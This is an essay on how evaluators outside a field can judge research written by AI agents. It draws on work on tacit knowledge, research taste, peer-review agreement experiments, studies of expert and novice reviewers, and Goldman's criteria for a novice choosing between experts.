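# Evaluating research by AI agents without a specialist's taste and tacit knowledge

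## What a specialist knows that a careful reader does not

Research evaluation means deciding whether a piece of research is sound, whether it is new and how much it matters. Science has mostly relied on specialists for this, meaning people who do research on the kind of question at issue. Journal editors send manuscripts to referees in the same field, and funding bodies convene panels of such referees. AI has begun to strain that arrangement. A research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a research task over many steps with little or no human help, can now produce a proposal, an experiment, a proof or a whole paper, and the person who has to decide what to do with it often works in another field. That person is a non-specialist evaluator, however skilled in their own field.

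On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs, but Experts Urge Caution*, they fall into 372 families of results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Many had not been verified by anyone outside the company, and the panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a program that checks formally written proofs step by step, but no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had already been removed and fourteen others had needed repair, which they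 say is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Even people close to the subject struggled with the papers. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

A programme officer at a foundation, trained in economics, might have to decide whether to fund work that builds on one of these manuscripts. She can more or less read it, check that the references exist, and, if it comes with a Lean certificate, find somebody to run it. But she still lacks most of what a mathematician in the area would bring to it, and she can tell little from the manuscript about what she is missing.

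### Validity, novelty and significance

Her decision involves three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Validity is whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In mathematics, a machine can check most of this using a Lean certificate, but somebody who understands the original problem still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses that problem and not an easier, related one. In an experimental field, judging validity requires knowing how measurements of that kind tend to go wrong. Novelty is whether the contribution was already known. To judge it, an evaluator needs to know the literature, including work that uses different terms for the same thing, and what people in the field know but never published. Significance is how much a result matters to the field or to its users if it is true. To judge that, the evaluator has to know what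 people in the field are trying to do and what they would do differently if they believed the result, which she cannot learn by checking the paper's argument line by line.

Michael Polanyi (1962), a physical chemist turned philosopher, divided scientific merit along similar lines in *The Republic of Science*. His criteria were plausibility, scientific value (which combines accuracy, importance to the system of science and the interest of the subject matter) and originality, which he measured by how much a discovery should surprise scientists. A discovery can rank higher on originality than on scientific value. Polanyi thought the discovery of Neptune, for example, was daring and ingenious but had no great systematic importance.

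Plausibility is a wider notion than validity, as an example from Polanyi shows. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published some simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing energies of up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. If true, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of atomic fission. The physicists Polanyi asked about it could find no fault with the experiment, but they did not believe the result, and none of them thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it. A careful outsider checking the same paper for errors would also have found none, but would have had no reason to share the physicists' disbelief.

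### Tacit knowledge

The idea that scientists hold this kind of unwritten knowledge also comes from Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) starts from Polanyi's slogan that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot tell how.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, defined the idea more practically. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he calls knowledge tacit if scientists can pass it on by personal contact but have not set it out, or cannot, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. Some of it is concealed, because a laboratory guards its tricks or a journal has no room for them. Some is left out because the writer does not realise that a detail needs stating and the reader does not know to ask. Some can be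 conveyed only by pointing or demonstration. Some is knowledge the experimenter does not know she has, such as a habit that a visitor copies without either of them noticing that it matters. And some resembles the ability to speak one's own language grammatically, which people exercise without knowing how.

Gravitational-wave physicists wanted sapphire for mirrors because a good crystal, once struck, rings for a very long time. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million. In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced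 a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists came to believe the Moscow results because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. They still believed them after the crystal their visitor had left behind failed to give a high Q in three weeks of trials with twenty different suspensions. The Moscow physicist then wrote that, according to the Moscow notebooks, it was not such a good crystal after all. In June 1999, after another visit and another week of work, the Glasgow group measured a Q of more than 100 million.

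On paper, that sequence looks like a failed replication with an excuse attached. Collins's account also contains specialist knowledge that would have changed how an outsider interpreted the evidence. A vibrating crystal can lose energy in many unnoticed ways but gain it in very few, so mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the reading too low. Someone who did not know that might discard one high report among many low ones as an outlier.

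Scholars disagree about how much of this is knowledge. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser, and found that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who copied a working model included its short electrical lead at the top without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. Thornton objects that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, which was passed on by copying. This matters to an evaluator because interviewing the laser's builders would not have revealed the lead's importance either.

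Other tacit knowledge is easier to get at. Collins reclassified tacit knowledge in a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), and Monoskop's *Harry Collins* gives the three classes: relational (what people could describe if someone made the effort), somatic (what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle) and collective (what belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language). Much of what the programme officer lacks is probably relational. Practitioners may have stopped using a dataset because they know that the instrument behind it was unreliable or its labels are wrong, without anyone writing a paper to say so. They may also know that a baseline, the existing method a new one is compared with, is weak. Mochi Lab's *how to research* warns that beating a weak baseline may mean little, however large the margin. An outsider who sees a big improvement in a table may not realise,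 as a specialist would, that the comparison was with a method nobody in the field would now choose.

### Research taste

People in a field consider a question exhausted when they have concluded that more of the same work will not get them anywhere. The question may still be open, and further work on it may be correct and even new. Their conclusion is a judgement about what is worth doing, and researchers call the capacity for such judgements taste.

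*Research Taste Exercises* (Chris Olah, 2021) defines research taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on. The term is also used more widely to cover other project decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which anomaly to chase, which experiment will settle something, and when to drop a line of work. In all these uses, the judgement comes before the outcome, which makes taste slow to learn. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher finds out only a few times a year whether her own choices were good. Olah's exercises are mostly ways to get feedback that takes less effort but is noisier. For example, a researcher might ask a mentor to score a list of ideas from one to ten, or watch what happens when somebody else tries an idea she once had.

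He adds that theoretical knowledge is only the minimum for taste, which also requires what he calls research intimacy, gained by working directly on problems in the area. An evaluator from outside the field can learn the theory by reading but cannot gain the intimacy that way, and taste she formed in another field may not carry over.

Specialists' taste can also be wrong, and Olah asks researchers to consider how their own community's taste has been wrong over the last few years. He prints a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who says that most of the errors in his research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in that but warns of survivorship bias, because the people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice. A specialist's opinion that a question is dead is still good evidence about its significance,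 but it tends to reflect the views of a particular school.

### The ladder of expertise

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans ordered the ways of knowing a science by how deeply a person has entered the community that practises it. The table is based on a Physics World review of the book, *Spot the physicist* (2008), and a set of reading notes, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009). The last column, which is not part of the original scheme, shows roughly where evaluators fit.

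| Level | How a person comes by it | Where it stops | Who tends to stand there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts, enough for a pub quiz | Allows no action: knowing how a bishop moves does not make a chess player | Anyone |
| Popular understanding | Serious journalism and popular books | Suits only settled science | A manager or funder new to the field |
| Primary source knowledge | Reading the field's research papers | May miss what the field thinks important | A diligent funder or analyst |
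| Interactional expertise | Long conversation with practitioners | Fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work | A manager of many years' standing |
| Contributory expertise | Apprenticeship and practice | Authority in a narrow area | A specialist |

Primary source knowledge is the level of expertise to worry about, because a conscientious outsider can reach it through hard work and mistake it for a specialist's. In 1999 the South African president Thabo Mbeki told the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature alleged that the anti-retroviral drug AZT was a danger to health, and he urged members to read it on the internet. The literature existed, and some of it was by scientists who had once led the field. Specialists no longer took it seriously, but a reader could not learn that from the papers. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins,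 Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) repeats an estimate of 10,000 avoidable deaths. Martin Weinel classed Mbeki's expertise as primary source knowledge and judged it insufficient for a technical decision of this kind, according to a summary of his study in Cardiff University's *Publications*.

Mbeki's parliamentarians lacked domain-specific discrimination, an insider's sense of which papers and people in a field to take seriously. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, describe it as the ability to make social judgements between a field's scientists and turn them into technical ones. The gravitational-wave physicists Collins studied judged a result by such things as their experience of working with the experimenter, the experimenter's previous failures, inside information, the style of the presentation, the size and prestige of the university, and nationality. Some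 of these criteria look like sound evidence and others like prejudice, and insiders may not always be able to tell which is which. Nearly all of the criteria concern the people behind a result, so they help little when the author is an agent.

Some evaluators do not fit neatly on the ladder. Directors of large scientific projects have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research. In another of the studies that Cardiff University lists, Collins and Gary Sanders found that directors do this by combining interactional expertise with "referred" expertise, which they bring from a field where they did work. In 2016 Collins and colleagues divided referred expertise into technical knowledge, which is useful only once the manager has learned the language of the new field, and knowledge of how scientists behave. An experienced manager knows, for instance, that the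 champion of an approach will often insist that it is simple and ready to apply and that rival ideas cannot work, and knows when to discount this.

In the same scheme, funders appear mainly under politics, as people who steer research with money. This is partly fair, because a foundation is entitled to its own view of what matters, but a programme officer cannot use her preferences to judge whether a proof is right. A researcher from a neighbouring field has the highest level of expertise in her own subject but possibly no more than primary source knowledge in this one.

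### Four papers and a filter

Collins, the physicist Paul Ginsparg and Luis Reyes-Galindo, a sociologist trained in physics, wanted to know whether anything in a paper's text would warn an outsider that specialists had stopped paying attention to the work. Ginsparg had founded arXiv, where physicists post their papers, and its automated filter flagged doubtful submissions for human moderators. The three researchers used the filter as a generous stand-in for a non-expert reader and ran four papers through it.

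The filter first compares the frequency of keywords and content words in a submission with the patterns of existing research communities, and flags the paper if it matches none. It then checks how the author uses the most common words, regardless of content, because Ginsparg had found that this also indicates whether someone belongs to a scientific community. Of 55,667 physics submissions in the year from July 2014, moderators rejected 537, and the filter had flagged 88% of the rejected papers that it could process.

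Collins chose the first two papers from his years with the gravitational-wave physicists. Joseph Weber had founded the field, but by about 1975 most of its members had stopped believing his claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 Weber and a co-author published a paper that linked pulses in his detector to gamma-ray bursts. The result would have merited a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but when Collins asked around in the late 1990s he found nobody who had read the paper. The filter did not flag it. The second paper, from 1989, reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had both responded to the supernova of 1987. Given the accepted sensitivity of the instruments, the star would have had to turn 2,400 solar masses into gravitational waves. One of the two detectors was Weber's, the Italian group were known supporters of his, and *Physical Review* had rejected the paper. The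 data source was discredited, but the filter registered only some uncertainty about which category of physics the text belonged to.

Reyes-Galindo picked the other two papers. In one, from 2015, the theorist Vladimir Mostepanenko returned to an argument from the early 2000s about how to model metal surfaces when measuring the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces very close together. The argument had not been settled, and younger researchers had moved on to other questions. An expert consulted by Collins and colleagues said that such papers are technically correct, but that people in the know react to them with "oh no, not this again!" Collins and colleagues do not report the filter's result for this paper separately, though arXiv had posted it in November 2014.

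The last was a 1978 paper by Robert Beyer on the pressure that sound exerts. Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors had once cited it in a manuscript. The senior author, who had published several papers in acoustics, approved the reference because it came from a highly ranked journal, had plenty of citations and included an interesting history of the concept. A referee from the core of the field told them to drop it because it belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s that he did not want revived. The filter would have accepted Beyer's paper as normal.

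Citation counts did not expose these papers either. Beyer's had 93 citations on Google Scholar in August 2015, accumulated steadily over the decades. The supernova paper had 67, at least one of them from authors trying to reduce its credibility. Weber's had eight, including three from Collins's own discussions of it and one from Weber's wife. A low count is not a reliable warning, because a large share of respectable papers also go uncited.

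Collins and colleagues concluded that living among the specialists may be the only way to learn domain-specific discrimination, and that reading the literature, even the primary literature, is no substitute. Their evidence is weak for so broad a conclusion. They put four papers through a word-counting filter, having chosen papers they expected to pass, and no human outsider read any of them. The evidence for Beyer's low standing comes from one referee, and some physicists still thought highly of Mostepanenko's work. The filter is also a poor model of a determined reader, who can search for replies and ask questions, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that systems with access to more information might discriminate better. The exercise does show that a paper specialists ignore can have the vocabulary and style of one they respect. Collins and colleagues add that they are discussing credibility,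 not truth. An evaluator who acquired the insiders' sense of a field would know what the field believes, including any beliefs that are wrong.

### Whether fluency is enough to referee

If contact with specialists is what counts, a person might learn to judge a field by talking to its members for long enough, without ever doing its work. Collins and Evans think so. They call this ability interactional expertise, and they hold that it makes peer review and committee work possible, since referees and panel members must regularly judge work they could not have done themselves. They test for it with an imitation game, in which an expert questions a group that includes physicists and a sociologist. If the expert cannot tell from the answers which is the sociologist, the sociologist is fluent. Collins had become so immersed in gravitational-wave physics that he could more or less pass.

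The reviewer for Physics World was not persuaded. The rules of the game forbid mathematical questions, on the grounds that physicists don't do mathematics when they referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many of them hardly need it. But an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was of course central to his work. The reviewer also argues that sociologists overrate interactions because they study them, while scientists spend most of their time reading, calculating and getting equipment to work. The reviewer concludes that a professional physicist from a different field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The physicist has done physics and has general skill with mathematics, instruments and data, which in the reviewer's view would surely matter more than a qualitative grasp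 of what the specialists considered important.

Polanyi would have given the reviewer some support. He argued that scientists can usually judge an area somewhat broader than their own, and that the overlap between these areas holds common standards together from astronomy to medicine. Collins asked physicists what level of mathematical understanding they had applied to the last paper they read. According to Cardiff University's summary of his paper, he concluded that mathematics is less central to understanding physics than people often claim, and that a division of labour is adequate. His finding describes how physicists read, but it doesn't show whether someone who skips a derivation would catch a mistake in it.

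The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Collins and colleagues conceded in 2016 that they still could not say exactly where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins for peer reviewers. They also held that, in many circumstances, someone with fluency alone should not have the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. By then they also accepted that the visiting physicist's skills have a role, provided she first learns to talk to the field's specialists.

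The answer to this disagreement seems to depend on what the referee is supposed to find. A physicist from a neighbouring field is probably the better choice for finding errors in calculations or data handling, and nothing in Collins's work suggests otherwise. But the four papers suggest that she is worse at judging whether anyone should care about a paper. Weber's last paper would have looked respectable, even exciting, to a physicist from another specialty, but a sociologist knew that the field had dismissed it. The senior author who approved the reference to Beyer came from a neighbouring field, like the referees Collins's critic trusted, and he missed what the specialist referee saw at once. These are anecdotes, however, and Collins selected some of them himself. Neither he nor his critic measured how often either kind of referee is right, as later experiments on reviewers have tried to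 do.

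## How accurately people review research, with and without specialist knowledge

Measuring how often referees are right requires knowing the right answer, and for most research nobody knows it. Experimenters have therefore used substitutes: whether a second set of referees reaches the same verdict, whether other researchers later cite the paper, whether the result replicates, or what a senior colleague thinks of the review.

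### How far reviewers agree with one another

A non-specialist's verdicts can hardly match those of specialists more closely than specialists' verdicts match each other. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how closely its reviewers agree. In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence randomly split the reviewers into two groups and had both independently judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021, chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling reviewers that a second copy of the paper was in circulation (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023).

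| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same share if both committees had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Each committee accepted only about a quarter of its papers, so two committees can agree on most papers, chiefly by rejecting the same ones, and still accept very different sets. The 2014 figure for reversed acceptances is based on few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 62%. The 2021 share of split decisions slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees split on about 27%.

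The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved why the verdicts had differed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some of the splits, one committee had found closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, so the difference had nothing to do with taste.

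Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is one reviewer's personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as *f<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*, where *f* is what all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is the reviewer's leniency, and *e* is the reviewer's own view of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variance of *f* was 1.28 and that of *e* was 1.27, so after accounting for leniency, about half the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share. Adding reviewers would average out some of this variation, but in their simulations each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

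Two committees could agree perfectly without being accurate, for example by both accepting the papers with the most references, as Cortes and Lawrence point out. As a rough check on accuracy, they counted the 2014 papers' citations after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be a little harsh, since the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look smaller. Citations are also a doubtful measure of merit, as Beyer's steadily cited paper on sound pressure showed.

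The experiments do set a rough limit on accuracy. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. By a standard result in test theory, when two committees' scores agree only this well, either committee's scores can have a correlation of at most about 0.75 with anything else, including the papers' true quality if somebody could measure it.

Specialists may do better than this, because many of these reviewers were not specialists in what they read. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that growth in submissions has worsened the match between papers and reviewers, which they give as one reason why conference acceptance is weak evidence about an agent-written paper. Better matching would probably raise agreement, but much disagreement would remain. When the 2021 chairs asked co-authors to rank their joint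 papers, the co-authors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew those papers as well as anyone.

### What changes when the reviewer is closer to the subject

Conference organisers do not assign papers to experts and outsiders at random, so their records cannot show what expertise contributes. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a grant competition at an American medical school that did assign proposals at random in its first round. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease, and 142 of the school's researchers judged them. These evaluators formed three groups of roughly equal size: people who had published on such diseases, people who had only co-authored with someone who had, and people with no link to the area. Each rated 15 randomly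 drawn proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research", which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not see applicants' names, and they neither knew of nor spoke to one another.

A librarian tagged every proposal with the standard subject headings that medical libraries use, and the team compared these with the headings on each evaluator's own publications to measure intellectual distance. Evaluators from outside the disease area scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those inside it. By the finer subject-heading measure, the most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest, after adjusting for each evaluator's general severity and for differences between the proposals. That is about half of the standard deviation that remained in the scores after the same adjustments.

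Boudreau and colleagues found that outsiders' scores were higher than experts' but no more scattered. If outsiders were merely less certain, their scores should have been more scattered, with about the same average. The paper's explanation is that experts notice more in a proposal, and most of what only they notice is faults, because a proposal's merits are usually plain to any competent reader. Boudreau and colleagues also considered whether close evaluators were marking down competitors. They would then have expected especially harsh scores for the very closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also highly novel, but they found neither.

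Adding more outsiders would not reveal the faults they all miss. When the team ranked the 150 proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone, a typical proposal's rank differed by 32 places from its rank based on all its evaluators' average score. Much of that difference is surely noise, because the expert ranking uses far fewer scores. But when the team adjusted the experts' scores to remove some of the noise, the two rankings differed more among the highest-rated proposals. The team takes this as a sign that experts notice subtle differences between good proposals. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knew which proposals were best.

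The same experiment covered novelty, which the team measured by how many pairs of a proposal's subject headings had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's scores but a lot lowered them, and a linear fit put the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel. That estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, and because the team could not assign novelty at random, the very novel proposals may have been worse. Evaluators from outside a proposal's area marked novel work down about as much as those within it, with no detectable difference, so a funder cannot expect to protect unusual ideas just by bringing in people from other specialties.

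Closeness had the opposite effect on the grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also biased in favour of them. She treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Related applicants might do better because their work is better, so she needed to compare applicants of similar quality. The paper's online appendix compares applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. The applicants' quality was similar regardless of how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members have more influence on a panel, so if applicants with more ties to them still get more grants, quality is an unlikely explanation.

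Li also found evidence that this closeness made panels better informed. According to Boudreau and colleagues' summary of her results, panels' decisions followed a citation-based measure of quality more closely for related proposals than for unrelated ones. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, meaning that they are at least as large. A funder who replaced close reviewers with impartial ones might therefore choose worse projects. This comparison leaves out some harms. In an article by the American Economic Association, Li worries that a field that looks like a club may put off people without connections in it.

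Differences between the two studies could explain why close reviewers were harsher at the medical school and kinder at the NIH. The medical school hid the applicants' names and had evaluators work alone, while NIH panels knew who had applied and discussed the applications together. Li's measure also picks up reviewers who know a particular scientist's work, while Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject matter. Close reviewers may judge the work harshly but favour colleagues whose names they recognise. This would fit both results, but neither study tested it.

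Discussion may also affect reviewers' scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could revise their scores after seeing other people's. Whether those other people worked in a similar area made no measurable difference. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favourable one. Discussion may therefore help a panel's experts alert others to the faults they find, but mistaken criticism would spread in the same way.

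### What beginners and laypeople can do

The evaluators at the medical school were all accomplished researchers, averaging about a hundred publications each. The best evidence on people with much less training comes from experiments in which they predict whether a result will replicate, meaning that it will appear again when another team repeats the study. Their predictions can be checked against an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

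Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked 233 people, recruited online or from first-year psychology students, to predict which of 27 social-science studies had replicated. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Participants who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 67% among those who were also given the strength of the original evidence, as a Bayes factor (a number comparing how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect) and a verbal label such as "moderate evidence".

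Those percentages should be compared with what someone could score by giving the same answer for every study. *Predicting replicability*, an analysis of several forecasting projects, reports that between 36% and 62% of studies replicated in the large replication projects. Giving the same answer every time could therefore score up to 64% in some projects. Laypeople who had only a description did not clearly beat that. They did better when they also saw the Bayes factor, but they might have been following a simple rule of trusting strong evidence.

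Experts have had mixed results on the same kind of task. Marcoci and colleagues report that prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, were right for 73% of 103 published findings. On 22 tests of whether established theories held in a new setting, markets and surveys were right only half the time. The most qualified group, cancer researchers with an average of about 90 papers each, did worst. They predicted whether repeats of five mouse experiments would find a significant effect in the same direction, and only 30% of their predictions were correct. None of the five replicated, so most of these experts had been too trusting. Five experiments are too few to show that expertise hurts, but the result is evidence against the idea that specialists always judge more strictly than non-specialists.

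Only Marcoci and colleagues gave beginners and experienced people the same task. Groups of each assessed 100 claims from early social and behavioural papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimated how likely each claim was to replicate, discussed their estimates and then estimated again. The team obtained results from 29 replication attempts large enough to be informative. Beginners classified 69% of those 29 claims correctly and experienced participants 61%, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. However, about two-thirds of the 29 claims replicated, so an assessor who predicted success every time would have done roughly as well as either group. The experienced participants were practised at assessing quantitative social science, but neither group had specialist knowledge across all the topics, so the study did not test specialists. It gives no reason to prefer experienced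 assessors over beginners for this task.

A useful review needs more than a yes or no. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether people whom a conference would normally turn away as reviewers could write one. They collected 19 machine-learning papers that had no public reviews and asked students and recent graduates, nearly all from five American universities, to review one each. Of the 134 who did, the team picked the 52 whose reviews had impressed everyone who evaluated them, including the papers' authors where they had replied. Those 52 then reviewed for ICML 2020, another leading machine-learning conference. They had a senior researcher to consult and examples to follow, and were asked to fix common faults, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper.

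Senior members of the programme committee rated reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing which reviewers were in the experiment. The novices averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers 2.08. Regular reviewers from the novices' five universities averaged 2.11, so the novices' universities do not explain their higher scores. The novices also wrote much longer reviews, about 4,800 characters compared with 2,900, and revised them more often after the authors replied. They rated their own expertise slightly lower than the regular reviewers rated theirs, but were just as confident.

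Stelmakh and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The novices had three papers each, compared with an average of 5.4, and the papers fitted their interests better. First-time reviewers may try harder. Nobody defined quality for the raters, so they may have rewarded length. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of choosing good reviewers from the effect of mentoring them. More importantly here, the novices were studying machine learning, and 77% of them had already published. The experiment shows that a conference can find good reviewers among people with limited track records, but it provides little evidence about someone trained in economics.

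### How well the evidence supports a pattern

These results suggest that careful outsiders do well when the relevant information is on the page, and worse when they have to supply it themselves. The laypeople improved when they were told how strong the evidence was. The novices did well at close reading and at responding to authors. The distant medical researchers gave higher scores, apparently because they missed problems a specialist would have noticed. Stelmakh and colleagues similarly suggest that junior reviewers check technical details such as proofs, while senior reviewers judge the broader picture and the likely impact.

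The support for this pattern is thinner than it looks, because the studies used different people and different definitions of good judgement.

| Study | Who judged | What counted as good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The NeurIPS experiments | Conference reviewers of mixed expertise | Agreement with another committee; in 2014, also later citations |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Medical researchers near to and far from the topic | No standard: only how scores varied with distance |
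| Li | NIH panel members | Funding decisions that follow a citation-based measure of quality |
| Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers | Laypeople and first-year students | A correct prediction of replication |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Beginners and practised assessors | A correct prediction of replication |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Machine-learning students and regular reviewers | A senior reviewer's rating of the review |

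None of these studies gave specialists and true outsiders the same papers and then checked both groups' judgments against a known answer. None asked laypeople how much a result matters to a field, so they don't directly test the common belief that outsiders are worst at judging significance. That belief rests mainly on cases like those Collins and his colleagues collected.

The studies also give little reason to trust an outsider's judgment of validity. Replication is only part of validity, because an effect can appear every time and still not mean what the paper claims, for instance if the instrument measures something else. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see problems that others miss, including problems of feasibility and correctness, which belong to validity as much as to taste. At NeurIPS, committees overlooked incorrect proofs that another committee caught, so even a panel chosen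 for its knowledge of the field can miss an error.

Outsiders have the advantage of being less likely to have colleagues to favour or a school of thought to defend, and Li found that such loyalties can influence who gets money. But the evidence from the medical school suggests that outsiders tend to be too generous. If a programme officer receives an enthusiastic report from a scientist in a distant specialty and a cooler one from a scientist in the area, the second scientist may simply have noticed more of the problems.

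## Why research written by AI agents is harder to judge

A funder who receives conflicting reports from two experts, and can't judge the science herself, has to decide which expert to believe. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can do this with good reason without becoming an expert. He thought she sometimes can, much as a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and all five work differently when the author is an AI agent.

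### What a novice can learn about the author

Goldman calls most statements in an expert's argument esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She can still watch how two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quickness and smoothness, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. An agent can answer almost any objection in seconds and in fluent prose, whether or not the answer is right. The funder therefore learns nothing from its quickness, and she learns less from even a full set of rebuttals than she would if a person had worked them out.

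Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. Suppose expert X believes a claim. Let *a*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that X would believe it if it were true, and *a*<sub>0</sub> the chance that X would believe it if it were false. Expert Y then agrees with X. Let *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub> be the chances that Y would agree with X if the claim were true and if it were false. A novice who hears both should multiply her odds on the claim by

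(*a*<sub>1</sub> / *a*<sub>0</sub>) × (*b*<sub>1</sub> / *b*<sub>0</sub>).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, *b*<sub>1</sub> equals *b*<sub>0</sub>, the second fraction is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The extreme case is a guru's disciple, who always agrees, but Y's agreement would also add nothing if Y agreed 40% of the time whether X was right or wrong. Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y has some way of noticing X's mistakes, such as running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasons.

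In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and thinks the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, the warning against counting probably applies to agents. Ten runs of one model share the same training, so if the model has picked up a false belief about a field, most of the runs will probably repeat it. Their agreement can still rule out errors that vary from run to run, such as a miscopied number.

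Third parties' assessments include degrees and professional posts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because the people who award them vouch for the candidate's methods and beliefs. Agents have no such credentials. The nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, which measures how well a model answers questions that somebody already knows how to mark.

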